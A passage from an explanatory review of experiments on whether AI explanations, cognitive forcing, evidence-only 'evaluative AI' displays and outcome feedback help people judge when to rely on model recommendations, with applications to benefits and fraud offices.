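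Explanations did not significantly change accuracy. Participants followed the predictions significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none. In an exploratory analysis, their acceptance of wrong predictions rose at least as much as their acceptance of right ones. Participants learned the correct answer after every case, so a lack of feedback can't explain the result.

GPT-4o is now an old model, but Marusich and colleagues also generated explanations with newer ones and found no reason to expect a very different outcome. A better model would still work from the same SHAP values, unless its instructions also asked it to look for problems in the data. Lukassen and colleagues suggest placing a separate warning about unusual inputs before the narrative. This resembles the red message that helped people correct the price of the odd apartment, and it would work equally well without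 an attribution.

An office could generate written attributions for every file at little cost, but its staff would have to read them, and this format slowed people down the most in the student drop-out experiment by Spillner and colleagues. Staff might still say that the text helped. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) found in an experiment with 200 people that explanations changed how predictable a system felt but not how accurately people predicted its behaviour. An agency that judged a pilot by a staff survey could therefore easily draw the wrong conclusion about whether the text helped.

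### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

People may also fail to benefit from explanations because they don't think hard enough about them. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested a remedy from medicine called cognitive forcing, which interrupts quick judgements at the moment of decision. In the three versions they tried, participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's, waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

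The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Its explanations listed the carbohydrate reduction and similarity in flavour for each suggested replacement, and the researchers intended them to be comparable to SHAP explanations. Two comparison groups saw the suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of them also saw the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The table shows how well participants chose the ingredient to remove.

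| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but total accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, correct choices fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing groups still did much worse than people who had no AI.

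The 16-point reduction is an average over the three designs, which did not differ significantly from one another, so it isn't specific to deciding first. The experiment shows that these designs helped people resist wrong advice, but not whether the explanations contributed, because every group with an AI also had them.

Buçinca and colleagues also examined who benefited. Overreliance fell from 77% to 57% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mainly helps the first group and could widen the gap between users. The evidence for this is weak, because the two reductions differ by only 7 points and each comes from only about half the participants.

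Participants found the forcing designs more complex. When the AI was wrong, they did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. Participants who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most from the forcing designs but liked them less than immediate explanations.

Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 participants in which AI recommendations biased judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce that bias. Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies in which radiologists who decided first relied less on an AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

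Many of the disappointing results for attributions come from experiments in which people decided first so that researchers could measure reliance. Deciding first is therefore not enough to make attributions useful.

One reason may be that people read explanations less closely when the AI agrees with them. In their second round of data collection, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Of those who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% missed it. The AI agreed with everyone's first choice on that case, so participants had little reason to read further. Across all cases, they spent only about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

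Deciding first therefore directs attention to disagreements, where an explanation is most likely to help, but it leaves shared mistakes unexamined. In the earlier example, the officer whose mistakes were unrelated to the model's would agree with it on the wrong answer in six of 100 cases, and would probably skim the explanation in all six.

When the AI disagreed with participants' first choice, they switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% of the time if it was wrong. The odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with written attributions as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with bar charts. Both estimates are very imprecise. Researchers also tested the text and charts in a later round with a different AI, so the comparison with no explanation isn't randomised. Highlighting, which they tested alongside no explanation, had no significant effect.

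More switching is useful only if people switch when the AI is right. Participants with no experience of AI who saw written attributions switched almost as often when the AI was wrong (73.3% of cases) as when it was right (76.7%).

For a busy office, the main drawback of deciding first is that staff have to work through each file without help. If an agency bought the system to save that work, it would lose much of the benefit. A 30-second wait per file adds 100 minutes a day if the office handles 200 files daily. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision. An office could, for example, hide the recommendation for scores close to the threshold. Hiding it for a random sample of files as well would show how often staff reach a different answer on their own.

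### Evidence for and against each option

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes withholding the recommendation. It compares two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster tells you the right answer and defends it, while Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you evidence for and against it. Most decision-support systems work like Bluster, but only three of more than 100 people at a talk preferred Bluster.

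Miller calls the alternative evaluative AI. The user picks a possible answer, the machine shows the evidence for and against it, and the user can then look at another. He argues that experts tend to use intuition to narrow the options and then look for evidence about each, and that a recommendation interrupts this process and encourages them to fixate on one answer.

Le and colleagues tested a version of this with 302 people, who judged whether houses in Ames, Iowa, had a low, medium or high price. For each of six features, such as the age of the house, participants saw a "weight of evidence":

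weight of evidence = log [ P(feature value | this price range) / P(feature value | any other price range) ]

If the proportion of old houses is twice as high in the low price range as in the other two ranges combined, then a house's old age is evidence for a low price. The weight of that evidence is therefore a kind of feature attribution.

One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence for it. A second saw the same evidence without the recommendation or the price range that the evidence supported. The third saw the evidence for all three price ranges but no recommendation.

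| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Error score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Average time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

Hiding the recommendation explains essentially all of the fall in overreliance, because the second group agreed with wrong predictions about as rarely as the third. With the additional evidence, the third group agreed with the model's correct predictions much more often than the second group did, and with its wrong predictions no more often. This is one of the better results for attributions in these experiments, although the second group's display was unusually hard to interpret and there was no group without attributions.

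The result also depends on how often the model was wrong, and here it was wrong in half of the 12 cases. Compared with the first group, the third rejected 20.6 percentage points more of the wrong predictions and 6.6 points more of the right ones. If people behaved the same way with a better model, the third group's extra rejections would include more right predictions than wrong ones once the model was right more than about 76% of the time. The third group would become less accurate than the first before that point, because there were three price ranges and someone who rejects a wrong prediction can still choose another wrong answer.

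The evidence can mislead people even without a recommendation. For one house, all the evidence supported a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant chose medium, but the price was high.

Evaluative AI also has less to offer when there are only two options, because evidence for one is equally strong evidence against the other. An officer judging whether a loan applicant will repay would see the same chart twice with the signs reversed. The only real change would be the missing recommendation, which the officer could often work out by adding up the bars.

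*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) later used a two-option task in which 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some worked without AI, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People exploring evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

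Benk and Miller argue that accuracy hides a change in how much evidence people require. Suppose two fraud reviewers each see 100 frauds and 100 legitimate payments. One flags 50 of the frauds and 16 legitimate payments, and the other flags 84 and 50. Both are right 134 times out of 200, but the second reviewer requires much less evidence before flagging a payment. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, measures this threshold separately from the ability to tell the two kinds of payment apart:

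threshold = −½ [ Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate) ]

Here *Z* converts a rate into standard deviations. The first reviewer's threshold is about 0.5 and the second's is about −0.5.

Compared with people who had no AI, those who saw recommendations had thresholds 0.19 lower, and those who also saw explanatory information and signs of uncertainty had thresholds 0.34 lower. People who explored evidence without a recommendation had thresholds 0.09 lower. That difference could be due to chance, as could the gap between 0.09 and 0.19, so the advantage of withholding recommendations is uncertain. An office that misses too many frauds may also want a lower threshold so that its staff flag more cases.

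Miller recommends the approach for medium- and high-stakes decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore, not for every decision. It could suit a panel deciding whether to remove a child from home, but not a benefits office that has to clear hundreds of applications a day.

### Feedback and training

People might learn to use attributions if they were told the outcomes of their decisions. The pooled experiments provided only suggestive evidence for this. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) tested it directly by randomising both outcome feedback and attributions.

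Across two experiments, 1,511 participants estimated how likely couples were to want a second date after speed dating. They made each estimate alone, then revised it after seeing a prediction from a model that was about 79% accurate. Some saw no explanation, some saw a SHAP chart of the inputs that most affected the model's predictions overall, and some saw a LIME chart for that couple. After each revised estimate, half of each group learned whether the couple had gone on a second date.

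Neither chart significantly improved accuracy in either experiment. Feedback improved it in the first experiment but not significantly in the second. Combining a chart with feedback had no greater effect than the sum of their separate effects, so feedback did not make the charts useful. But each person had only ten scored cases, and someone might need far more to learn when a chart is misleading.

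Feedback had a larger effect on how much people relied on the model. Ahn and colleagues measured this with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's prediction)

If someone starts at 40%, sees a prediction of 80% and settles on 60%, the weight is 0.5. Feedback raised the average weight, but it also made people more erratic. The share of estimates that went past the model's prediction rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that moved away from it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. People often moved away after trusting the model in a case where it did worse than their own first estimate. One bad outcome is weak evidence about a model that is right 79% of the time, so feedback on single cases can mislead people.

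A summary over many cases would be less misleading. A benefits office can't wait a year for each outcome, but it could give new staff a set of closed files, let them decide with the model's help, and then show them how often they were right when they overruled it. This would take a few hours per person and would be worth doing even if the office never used attributions. The files would need to include cases that the office later investigated regardless of the model's score. Otherwise, staff would learn only from cases chosen for their scores.

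There is less evidence on training people to avoid errors in reasoning. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which teaching clinicians about common pitfalls improved diagnosis less than prompts at the moment of decision, such as checklists. Spillner and colleagues' study allows a rough comparison between participants with and without experience of AI, although people who seek out such experience may differ in other ways. Participants with experience switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 32.3% of cases, compared with 40.2% for those without. But when they were wrong, they also accepted the AI's correction slightly less often (47.1% compared with 51.0%). Much of the effect of experience may have been general scepticism, which an office could produce more easily by telling its staff how often the model is wrong.
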